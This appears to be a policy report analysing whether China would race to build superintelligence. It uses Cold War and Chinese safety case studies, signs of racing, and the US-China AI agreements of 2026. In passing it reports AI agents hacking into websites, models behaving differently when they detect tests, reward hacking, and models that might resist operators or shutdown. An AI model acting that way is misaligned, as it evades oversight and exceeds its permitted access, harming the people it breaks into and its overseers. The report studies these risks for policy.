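All three uncrewed tests of the Soviet Soyuz spacecraft had failed, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. One spacecraft was lost during its return, another test ended in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad, and searchers recovered the third spacecraft, which had a hole in its heat shield, from the bottom of a lake. The obvious next step was another uncrewed test, but no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also wanted a flight, probably around May Day. Most of the engineers recommended going ahead with a crew, but one department chief,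 Ivan Prudnikov, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing.

On April 14, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft that were to meet in orbit. According to The Space Review, Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he lacked confidence in the flight but saw no "sufficiently weighty grounds to object". Komarov took off on April 23. A solar panel failed to open, much of the steering equipment stopped working, and the next day his parachutes failed.

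The chief designer, Vasilii Mishin, later complained about officials who shouted "Let's go, let's go!" at exhausted engineers. He also insisted that the pressure caused no mistakes, because nobody would have approved a system he wasn't sure of. Kamanin's diary suggests that it did cause mistakes. Officials had asked people for a reason to stop, but after three failures they should have required a justification for flying at all.

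The redesign took 18 months. Benningfield (2017) writes that this delay ended any Soviet chance of winning the Moon race, but that is doubtful, because NASA also flew no astronauts for about 20 months after its fire, and the Soviet Moon rocket later failed on all four of its launches. Still, haste probably lost both countries more time than it saved. The review board noted that safety and mission success both require a reliable spacecraft. In plutonium production, by contrast, dumping the waste into a river did not make the plutonium any less useful to Moscow.

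### Germ weapons after the ban

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme two years later. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, after their negotiators removed on-site inspections from the British draft. By the time the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union was breaking it. The Soviet programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order.

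The Soviet Union pursued biological weapons after the United States had stopped, so this wasn't a race in the strict sense. Russia still keeps the documents on the Soviet decision secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, suggests several causes, including the foreign threats Moscow perceived and biologists who used the military to get support for genetic engineering. Moscow might also have believed that Washington was cheating, because until mid-1971 American agencies used a double agent to feed it false reports of a secret programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the reports made no difference, but the party documents he cites start in 1986, so they can't settle the matter. If he is right, the American decision to give up a whole class of weapons was not enough to make Moscow do the same.

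The Soviet biological weapons program offered little military benefit for its risk. Its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

Senior Soviet officials knew about the breach. When an administrator brought the foreign ministry a written denial in 1990, a deputy minister told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013). Soviet officers habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev, but Leitenberg says party documents prove he knew the programme existed. Gorbachev still denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher, at a time when he was losing power and had allied himself with hardliners.

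### China's bombs

China also took large risks to get nuclear weapons. It kept its bomb programme going through the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and tested its first device in October 1964. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead about 900 kilometres across its own territory. If the engine had failed in flight, the warhead could have fallen on Chinese citizens.

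China largely declined to compete in the nuclear arms race. The American arsenal peaked at more than 30,000 warheads and the Soviet one at about 40,000, while China kept a few hundred at most for decades. In 1981 it deployed its first missiles that could reach the continental United States, and 20 years later it still had only about 20 of them. Chinese leaders said that a small force was enough to deter an attack, since no enemy could be sure of destroying all of it. In the terms used for AI races, they thought winning brought little advantage.

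Poverty is another possible explanation for China's small arsenal. China could not have afforded a superpower's arsenal in the 1970s, and its forces began to grow quickly only after it became rich. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. Beijing may also have decided that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons had made a small force too vulnerable. It changed a four-decade policy within a few years, without announcing the change. Both explanations suggest that China's restraint depended on circumstances.

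### China's trains and reactors

China opened its first 350 km/h railway line in 2008, just before the Beijing Olympics, and built thousands of kilometres more in the next three years. The party removed the railway minister for corruption in February 2011, and in April his successor announced that top speeds would fall to 300 km/h. Beijing therefore began to slow the trains before the Wenzhou crash that July, which people usually credit for the change.

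On July 23, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou. A train stopped on a viaduct, the signals wrongly showed the track as clear, and a second train ran into the first, killing 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage within a day or so, and furious users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, accused the railway ministry of a cover-up. In August the government cut speeds on slower lines too, ordered inspections and suspended approvals of new railways. Its investigation found that the signalling equipment had serious design flaws and that the ministry had been lax in approving it, and it held 54 officials responsible. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometres an hour in 2017.

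Beijing responded even faster to the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, which began on March 11, 2011. Five days later the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks on existing ones. China then had more than 25 reactors under construction, more than any other country. Approvals resumed in October 2012, with stricter design standards and only for coastal sites. Officials had discussed a 2020 target of at least 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, but they settled on 58, and China reached about 50. Beijing was more cautious than Washington in this case, since American regulators approved two new reactors in Georgia during the Chinese halt.

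The two cases show that Beijing will give up some speed for safety when the public knows about the danger and the sacrifice is bearable. But China was not racing a hostile state in either case, and slowing its trains did not weaken it relative to the United States. Both cases also date from before Xi Jinping took power and tightened control of social media. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19, which suggests that local officials still did not reliably pass bad news to national leaders.

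### What separates the cases

| Case | Who was harmed | Could the public see it? | Did leaders fear for the state's survival? | Did leaders have a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak | Workers, villagers | Not officially until 1989 | Yes | Officials did by 1951 |
| Apollo 1 | Astronauts | Yes | No | A general one, in 1964 |
| Soyuz 1 | A cosmonaut | The death, but not the causes | No | Yes, in diluted form |
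| Soviet germ weapons | People near one plant | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Wenzhou | Passengers | Yes | No | Unclear |
| China's nuclear halt | Nobody in China | Yes, in Japan | No | Yes, from abroad |

Public visibility made the clearest difference to how states behaved, but mainly after something had gone wrong. Soviet leaders launched a cosmonaut even though they knew his death would humiliate the country. After he died, they stopped flying and redesigned the spacecraft. At Mayak and in the germ-weapons programme, where the state controlled what people knew, dangerous work continued for years after officials understood the danger.

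Fear for the state's survival may explain why Moscow accepted so much harm at Mayak, but China's leaders faced threats from both superpowers and still kept their nuclear arsenal small instead of racing to build more weapons. Their beliefs about what would keep the country safe seem to have mattered more than how frightened they were.

Getting better information to leaders has limited benefits. Gorbachev knew enough about the germ weapons to act, but did not. In the Soyuz case, senior officials received the facts about each fault, but no one with authority told them plainly that the flight should not go ahead.

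Secrecy, fear and distant victims tend to occur together, so half a dozen cases can't show which of them matters most. Choosing cases because they ended in disaster also leaves out the races that people ran carefully. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build nuclear submarines, and the US Navy has never had a reactor accident at sea that released significant radiation. In 1961, a reactor leak on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed eight sailors within weeks. The United States was both more careful and ahead, as most of the mathematical models of races would predict. But it was careful mostly about reactors. In 1963 it lost the submarine Thresher and 129 people, probably because a pipe burst.

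### Where AI is different

Some AI precautions, such as DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, are needed for the product to work, as a parachute is for a spacecraft. Others, like safe waste storage at Mayak, protect strangers, and the product works without them. For example, a model can write excellent software even if it would also help someone make a pathogen. A government in a hurry would be most tempted to skip the precautions that only protect strangers.

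Unlike the pollution of the Techa, loss of control could also harm the leaders who took the risk. That should make them more careful than Stalin was, provided they believe the warnings. But the officials who surveyed the river could measure its contamination, and there is no comparable way to measure whether a model will resist its operators. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A Politburo member who hears conflicting advice can therefore easily accept whichever is more convenient.

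Coming second may also be worth less in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States and was still protected by it, as was China, which got it 19 years after the United States and built far fewer weapons. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a lasting lead, a late and modest Chinese effort would not offer the same protection, and Beijing's long nuclear restraint would be a poor guide to how it would act in an AI race.

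The governments in these cases mostly improved safety after something had gone wrong, and they were still able to act. Small AI accidents could also prompt safety improvements, and OpenAI's pauses after its agents' break-ins suggest that they sometimes do. But a severe loss of control might leave no one able to fix what went wrong.

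## What could push Beijing to race, and what signs would show it?

Beijing would be most likely to start racing if its leaders believed that general AI was only a few years away, that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage, and that China could still be first. American chip controls and talk of dominance matter mostly because they affect those beliefs. So far they seem to have made Beijing more protective of its technology without prompting a visible crash programme. By late 2026, only two of the signs outsiders could watch had clearly changed: limits on researchers' travel and plans to restrict AI exports. Both also have ordinary explanations unrelated to a race.

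### A leap in American AI

An American breakthrough in using AI to build better AI would probably alarm Beijing more than any speech or sanction. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems could help engineers build the next generation, which would help them even more, so that progress keeps speeding up. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues say its early stages are arguably visible already, because coding agents now do much of the engineering at AI companies.

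Suppose American labs lead by eight months, and AI assistance then doubles the speed of their research for a year while Chinese labs continue at the old pace. The American labs make two years' progress in that year, and their lead grows to 20 months. If the Politburo saw this starting, it might decide that it had one last chance to catch up, or that it was already too late. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is far enough behind waits. Much would depend on whether Chinese labs could copy the new methods, as they have partly done with earlier American models.

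A strong American AI model alarmed Beijing in 2026 but did not start a race. Anthropic's Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, and Chinese officials feared that the United States would use it against Chinese interests, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which draws on Reuters. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security firm 360, argued that China should build its own equivalent, a job for which his company would be an obvious candidate. But the measures that officials discussed with AI companies were mostly defensive. They considered keeping foreigners away from China's best models, treating theft of AI technology as a national security offence, and limiting who could invest in AI startups. The Politburo's wording on AI barely changed that summer. However, a good hacking model is a much weaker signal than AI that visibly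 builds its own successor.

A leap of that kind might change how soon China's leadership expects AGI. In 2025 most of the country's influential policy advisers did not expect it soon. A breakthrough at a Chinese lab might change their minds faster than an American one, since officials could examine the system themselves and would not have to wonder whether a foreign company was exaggerating to attract investors.

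A government that thinks AGI is near has more reason to worry about controlling it, so it won't necessarily become reckless. But fear of losing the race can outweigh that worry. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, three American writers on AI strategy, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the danger of rogue AI, but they are also less likely to attack another country's data centres to prevent it.

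### Chip controls and the June suspension

In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Nobody could instantly check where users were, which led to temporary shutdowns around the world. Washington eased the rules on Fable after the model got more safeguards, but still limited Mythos to selected American organisations. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that a country relying on American AI might lose it overnight. That is a reason for China to build its own AI, though not necessarily to build it first.

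Fear of Mythos strengthened Beijing's wish to protect its own technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). But Chinese officials were worried about leaks well before June. In December 2025 Meta had agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts. (MOFCOM is China's commerce ministry.)

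On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including unpublished weights, if the model reached 10²⁶ training calculations or two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. Foreigners could still use the models through apps and websites, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The draft has a similar purpose to the American restrictions, and Beijing may have copied the idea. The controls would make China's AI harder to take abroad but wouldn't speed up its development.

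Chip controls, an older grievance, could convince China's leaders that Washington means to keep the country weak and that only Chinese AI running on Chinese chips can protect it. China's push for domestic chips fits this account. Chinese chipmakers now have 41 percent of the domestic market for AI processors, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said Beijing had broadly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own".

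Beijing has turned down chips, which a government in a hurry would be unlikely to do. Export controls therefore seem to be pushing China toward a race slowly, by strengthening the case for a domestic chip industry that might make one possible in the 2030s.

Beijing's immediate reaction to new controls has also been restrained. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, except for companies headquartered in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Two days after the announcement, Xi greeted Trump at Shenzhen airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader before, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth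 at APEC*. He told Trump that the two countries should prevent escalation and manage the differences they couldn't resolve.

### Talk of dominance, and Taiwan

American officials have said for years that the United States must dominate AI. If Chinese leaders take this literally, they might expect Washington to use a powerful AI against them, which would make coming second look much worse. American talk of dominance could also help Chinese companies that want lighter rules at home. Abiri argues that people in both countries use the image of an arms race to oppose regulation.

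Washington's vocabulary adds a risk of misunderstanding. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". In translation, an American plan for better "super intelligence" in tax offices could sound far more ambitious than it is.

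But there is little evidence that American rhetoric has changed Beijing's course. Chinese officials have known since 2024 that an American commission wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI, yet the five-year plan they published in 2026 still only calls for exploring general AI. They probably pay more attention to chips and budgets than to rhetoric, and American actions have been less consistent. In November, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

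A crisis over Taiwan could have a larger effect. Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a blockade or war could cut off both the United States and China. American labs use far more of those chips, so they might lose more of their expected growth, and their lead could shrink just as the two governments became more hostile. In mathematical models of AI races, a small lead and high hostility are close to the worst combination for safety. The crisis would also hurt China's AI, since Chinese developers would probably lose the foreign chips they buy and rent, and a war would use money and electricity that data centres need.

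Rendall and colleagues mainly worry about the reverse effect, that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war. The race and a crisis could each make the other worse. Neither Beijing nor Washington seemed to want a crisis in November 2026. Xi asked the United States to "avoid major disruptions" over Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

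### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself alarm another, which responds in kind, even if neither wants a fight. For example, Washington keeps a strong hacking model from foreigners so that criminals and spies can't use it. Chinese officials see a weapon that only Americans may hold, and start planning to keep their own best models at home. American officials then see a rival becoming secretive and wonder what it is hiding. China's commerce ministry said its October proposal would stop hostile groups from using Chinese AI to attack critical infrastructure, and American officials could defend their restrictions on Mythos in much the same way.

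AI makes the dilemma harder to escape because governments can't count it the way they count missiles. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are used to serve customers or to train a superintelligence. Tests of AI ability are also imprecise, so governments may disagree about who is ahead.

Fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could push Beijing to race. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. Others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. China has more to fear if Fearon is wrong, because it has far fewer warheads than the United States.

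In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues used this reasoning to warn the American government against racing. They argue that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of what it had built. They write that China does not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence", but that the United States could "goad Beijing into a contest". They see the repeated loosening of American chip controls as a sign that even the United States has not raced consistently.

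Their case that China isn't racing, which rests on its public behaviour and the lack of nuclear-style secrecy, is stronger than their case that Americans could provoke it to race. They cite only a magazine essay for the claim that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, and they give no example of Chinese leaders changing their AI plans because of something Americans said. The mechanism is plausible, and events in 2026 give it some support, since Beijing tightened its controls while Washington was tightening its own, although guarding technology is different from speeding up its development.

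The argument also assumes that China mainly wants security. If its leaders wanted to dominate others, American restraint would not reassure them and might look like an opportunity. The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. Even then, restraint would keep the United States from adding a second reckless project, though it would not prevent China's.

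### Is racing pointless for a country so far behind?

Supporters of tight chip controls can reply that provocation hardly matters if China cannot race. A state without enough chips has little to gain from skipping safety tests, because it would probably lose anyway. Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk give this argument some support. As of October 20, 2026, the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used roughly 2×10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold in China's own draft export rules.

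A wide lead may also make the leading state more willing to negotiate. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI.

But the reply works only if China's leaders agree that they are far behind, and newspapers reported several times in 2026 that the gap had almost closed. Chips may also become less important. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A state that is sure it can't win might still steal the front-runner's work or sabotage its data centres.

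Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to gain a "healthy lead", part of which it could later use for safety. This plan assumes that China would not attack while it still could, and that Washington would choose to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt both assumptions, and they see little concern for alignment in the current administration.

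Evidence from 2026 suggests that chip controls have slowed China's AI developers more than they have provoked Beijing. Chinese developers lacked compute, yet Beijing still turned down some American chips and kept talking to Washington. The controls will have less effect as Chinese chipmakers improve, while the resentment they cause may last longer. Their value therefore depends on how the United States uses the time they provide.

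### Reasons for caution

A serious accident could make Beijing more careful, especially if it happened in China and the public knew about it. In 2011, when the dangers were visible, the government slowed its trains and stopped approving nuclear plants. An American accident might have the opposite effect. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents hacked into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate.

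The Party's need for control is a more constant reason for caution. In his July speech, Xi encouraged open-source AI, but his next point was about ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, connects this to a line Xi has used since 2014, that development and security depend on each other. China's rules on generative AI also require "equal emphasis" on the two. Webster thinks Beijing knows they can conflict and insists on both.

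The Party has shown that it will risk losing AI talent to keep control over researchers. Its travel limits could make it harder for companies to recruit and keep talented people, and could lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. A leadership that accepts this risk might also accept a delay to keep a powerful system under control. But officials can easily confuse control over people with control over AI. They can supervise everyone in a laboratory without knowing whether its model would resist a shutdown.

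Dependence on foreign chips gives Beijing another reason to avoid alarming Washington. If China openly declared a race to superintelligence, the United States would probably cut off its remaining access to those chips, including chips rented abroad. Trump's remark about Blackwell chips also gives China a small reason to wait. Beijing will have less reason for caution if Chinese factories catch up, and each new American restriction has the same effect because it leaves China with less access to lose.

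### Signs to watch

No single sign would settle whether Beijing had changed its mind. Leaders' statements are easy to observe but also easy to fake, while signs involving chips and laboratories are harder to disguise but harder for outsiders to see. Travel limits have changed the most. In September 2026 Chinese agencies began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Talks with the United States have continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the November meeting was the third between Xi and Trump that year and that they expected to meet again in December. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives the official reason for the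 October export proposal.

| Sign | Why it would indicate a shift | Reading in late 2026 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders call for reaching general AI first | Officials would treat it as an order and fund it | No clear shift; Global Times reports that Xi spoke to Trump about keeping AI under human control | The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI |
| The state gathers chips for one project | The largest training runs need many chips working together | Unclear; the five-year plan wants more central coordination, but ChinaTalk still describes China as short of compute | Making better use of idle data centres |
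| The government merges laboratories | Rivals would pool their staff and secrets | ChinaTalk still lists competing models from several companies | Rescuing companies that lose money |
| Labs stop publishing weights and research | Rivals could no longer learn from them | Partial; The Straits Times reports proposed licences, with easier procedures for open-source AI | Profit, or fear of misuse |
| Researchers need permission to travel | Knowledge would stay in the country | Yes, and InternetUA reports that the limits now cover some families | Fear of leaks and of American job offers |
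| Some models skip safety filing | Speed would matter more than control | Unclear; Webster quotes rules that still give development and security equal weight | Less paperwork for low-risk products |
| The military takes control of laboratories | AI would become a secret weapons project | Unclear; Shivam reports that the draft export rules cover agents for national defence | Ordinary military purchasing |
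| China leaves AI talks | It would no longer want to discuss limits | No; The Straits Times reports plans for another summit | Retaliation over chips or Taiwan |

The three unclear signs, about compute, filing and the military, are among the most important. A government could hide all three for a while, at least if the project were small.

Limits on open weights are an ambiguous sign. In his Transpacifica newsletter *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster suggests watching for labs that stop publishing their best models and for open models that carry government-set limits. Alibaba kept its top model private in the spring of 2026, but DeepSeek and Moonshot went on publishing theirs, so Alibaba's choice looked like a business decision. The October proposal is a stronger signal, because it would give the state a say in what leaves the country. It also created a registration system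 that took effect immediately, before the rules were final, and ChinaTalk found no precedent for that in earlier revisions of the export list. But technology that is already public would be exempt, and ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can.

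### How much one sign is worth

Travel limits show how an observer can weigh a sign without overreacting to it. Suppose the observer initially sees a 10 percent chance that China has begun to race. Suppose also that travel limits are 80 percent likely if China is racing and 40 percent likely under ordinary secrecy.

Out of 100 imagined cases, China is racing in 10 and not racing in 90. Travel limits appear in 8 of the 10 and 36 of the 90, or 44 cases altogether. China is racing in 8 of those 44, so an observer who sees the limits should put the chance that China is racing at about 18 percent. That is almost double the initial 10 percent, but it is still much more likely that China isn't racing.

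Travel limits may not even be twice as likely under a race as without one. China restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and executives at state companies long before it did the same to AI engineers, and it reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States in March 2025. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ACS that the limits were unsurprising when American companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The restrictions are also not confined to AI. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that in September China introduced nationwide exit bans for people who endanger its "industrial or technological security". If travel limits are only 1.2 times as likely under a race, observing them raises the estimated probability of a race from 10 percent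 to about 12.

Observers can also err by treating related signs as independent evidence. If the travel limits, their extension to families and the export proposal each doubled the odds, the estimate would reach 47 percent. But all three could come from a single worry about leaks, in which case the second and third would add very little evidence to the first.

A merger of the leading laboratories would be much better evidence, because it would be expensive and hard to explain in other ways. Suppose outsiders would see such a merger half the time if China were racing, and only 5 percent of the time if it weren't. Seeing one would by itself raise a 10 percent estimate that China is racing to 53 percent. Looking carefully and not seeing one would lower the estimate to between 5 and 6 percent.

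### Racing and cutting corners are different

Most of these signs would show that China was racing, but it could race without giving up safety. A government could gather its chips in one place, spend ten times as much on AI, and still refuse to release a model until testers had finished. The US Navy was careful with its reactors while competing with the Soviet Union to build nuclear submarines.

Some signs of racing could come with better safety. If labs stopped publishing weights, criminals could no longer download a strong model and remove its protections. If the government merged several laboratories, they would no longer need to rush to beat one another, and one strict safety team could oversee all the work. But outsiders would find it harder to check closed models or a merged laboratory, and researchers who couldn't travel would have fewer chances to work with foreign safety experts.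 Military control seems worse for both safety and outside scrutiny, because secrecy would hide accidents and the officers in charge would mostly want capability.

The October export proposal, which the commerce ministry justified partly on safety grounds, could lead Chinese companies to cut corners even without a race. ChinaTalk points out that a model whose weights are already public when the rules take effect will escape the restrictions, which gives companies a reason to hurry. A company might shorten its tests to meet that deadline and release a less safe model.

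Changes in companies' safety work would be better evidence of cutting corners. Observers could check whether companies test for less time before each release, stop reporting dangerous results, or give agents more freedom inside their own laboratories. The planned mandatory standard for agents is particularly worth watching. If early drafts required a person to approve an agent's high-risk actions but the final version exempted AI research, that would suggest Beijing was putting speed ahead of safety in the work where loss of control is most likely to begin.

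## What have governments agreed so far?

No agreement between China and the United States limits how fast either country may build AI or how unsafe its systems may be. They have signed declarations about shared risks, promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and agreed to hold talks and warn each other about serious incidents. The warnings could keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but a government could keep all these promises and still tell its labs to skip safety tests. In November 2026 President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set "joint guardrails" on AI. These could become the first real limit, but he gave no details.

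### The AI summits

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through problems of control. They agreed to study these risks together and to write policies for them, while accepting that each country's policies might differ. The declaration is a political statement with no legal force. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release.

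The most specific promise from any of the summits came from companies. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers, including one Chinese company, Zhipu, promised to decide in advance which risks they would consider intolerable. They would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This would be a real limit if the companies kept to it, but each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider can enforce them. A government that wanted to race could also order a company to ignore its promise.

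Later summits paid less attention to safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. China was among about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. In February 2026, the United States and China both backed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which consisted largely of voluntary projects.

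### Geneva and nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment the two countries have made about AI, but they gave up very little to make it. The United States had adopted the same policy on its own in 2022, and neither government is known to have wanted machines to make that decision. The statement doesn't cover software that detects an incoming attack or suggests targets, which could shape a decision that a person formally makes. It also doesn't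 limit what AI labs may train.

### Calls for a slowdown

After the break-ins by American AI agents in the summer of 2026, some of the companies responsible called for a slowdown, and OpenAI paused part of its training. The companies made these decisions themselves and could reverse them at any time.

Amodei's proposal to slow down only as far as the American lead allows is unattractive to Beijing. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and spend four of those months on extra safety work. The gap shrinks to four months if Chinese labs keep their pace and don't depend too much on copying American models, but it stays at eight if they slow down by the same amount. By slowing down, China would give up a chance to catch up and get only safer AI in return. Whether its leaders would consider that a good trade depends on how dangerous they think the next models will be.

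Beijing replied on September 15, when a foreign ministry spokesman urged governments to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI from getting out of control. China showed no sign of wanting to slow its own developers. A government can sincerely want safeguards, such as an identity and limited permissions for every AI agent, and still refuse to give up months of development, which would be a much bigger sacrifice.

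### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". The quoted remark was probably partly a complaint about American chip controls. Xi also asked that both countries keep AI under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

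The US and China each published a list of what their leaders had agreed, but they didn't sign a joint text on AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), an article in The Next Web, covers the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese government |
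|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

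The wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it together. The different names probably don't change what the talks cover. The Chinese list puts the AI item between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo.

A promise to exchange views is a very weak commitment, since either side could keep it by attending every session and rejecting everything the other said. Some American officials don't want the commitment to go further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports.

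### What the incident channel could do

The channel is the more practical of the two measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for it in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, where the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what the two governments would have to tell each other.

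If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, its developer might take days to notice and might not tell Washington at once. American officials would then have to decide whether to admit the break-in before they knew what the agent had taken. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The channel would help most if the two governments had agreed on a deadline for warnings and on what evidence to share, such as a record of the agent's actions, but the September lists contain neither.

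The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. China has also been unwilling to use crisis lines when relations were bad. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September list does include a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

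The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The analysts are probably right, but the channel deals with accidents after they happen. Shortening tests makes accidents more likely, and neither country promised to stop its labs from doing that.

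### From New York to Shenzhen

In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to share ways of keeping human judgment in command of AI. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, which suggests that the channel was not yet running.

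Sharing test methods is the part of this plan most likely to improve safety. Chinese developers do relatively little testing for catastrophic risks, and a tester who learns a better method can use it at home without waiting for a treaty. Each country also benefits when the other tests its models well, because an escaped agent can cross borders. But a good test of hacking skill may contain working attacks, so each government will probably keep some of its best material secret. Sharing a test also doesn't oblige anyone to run it, or to withhold a model that fails. Bessent spoke only of tests before release, which would miss a model that a lab kept for its own research.

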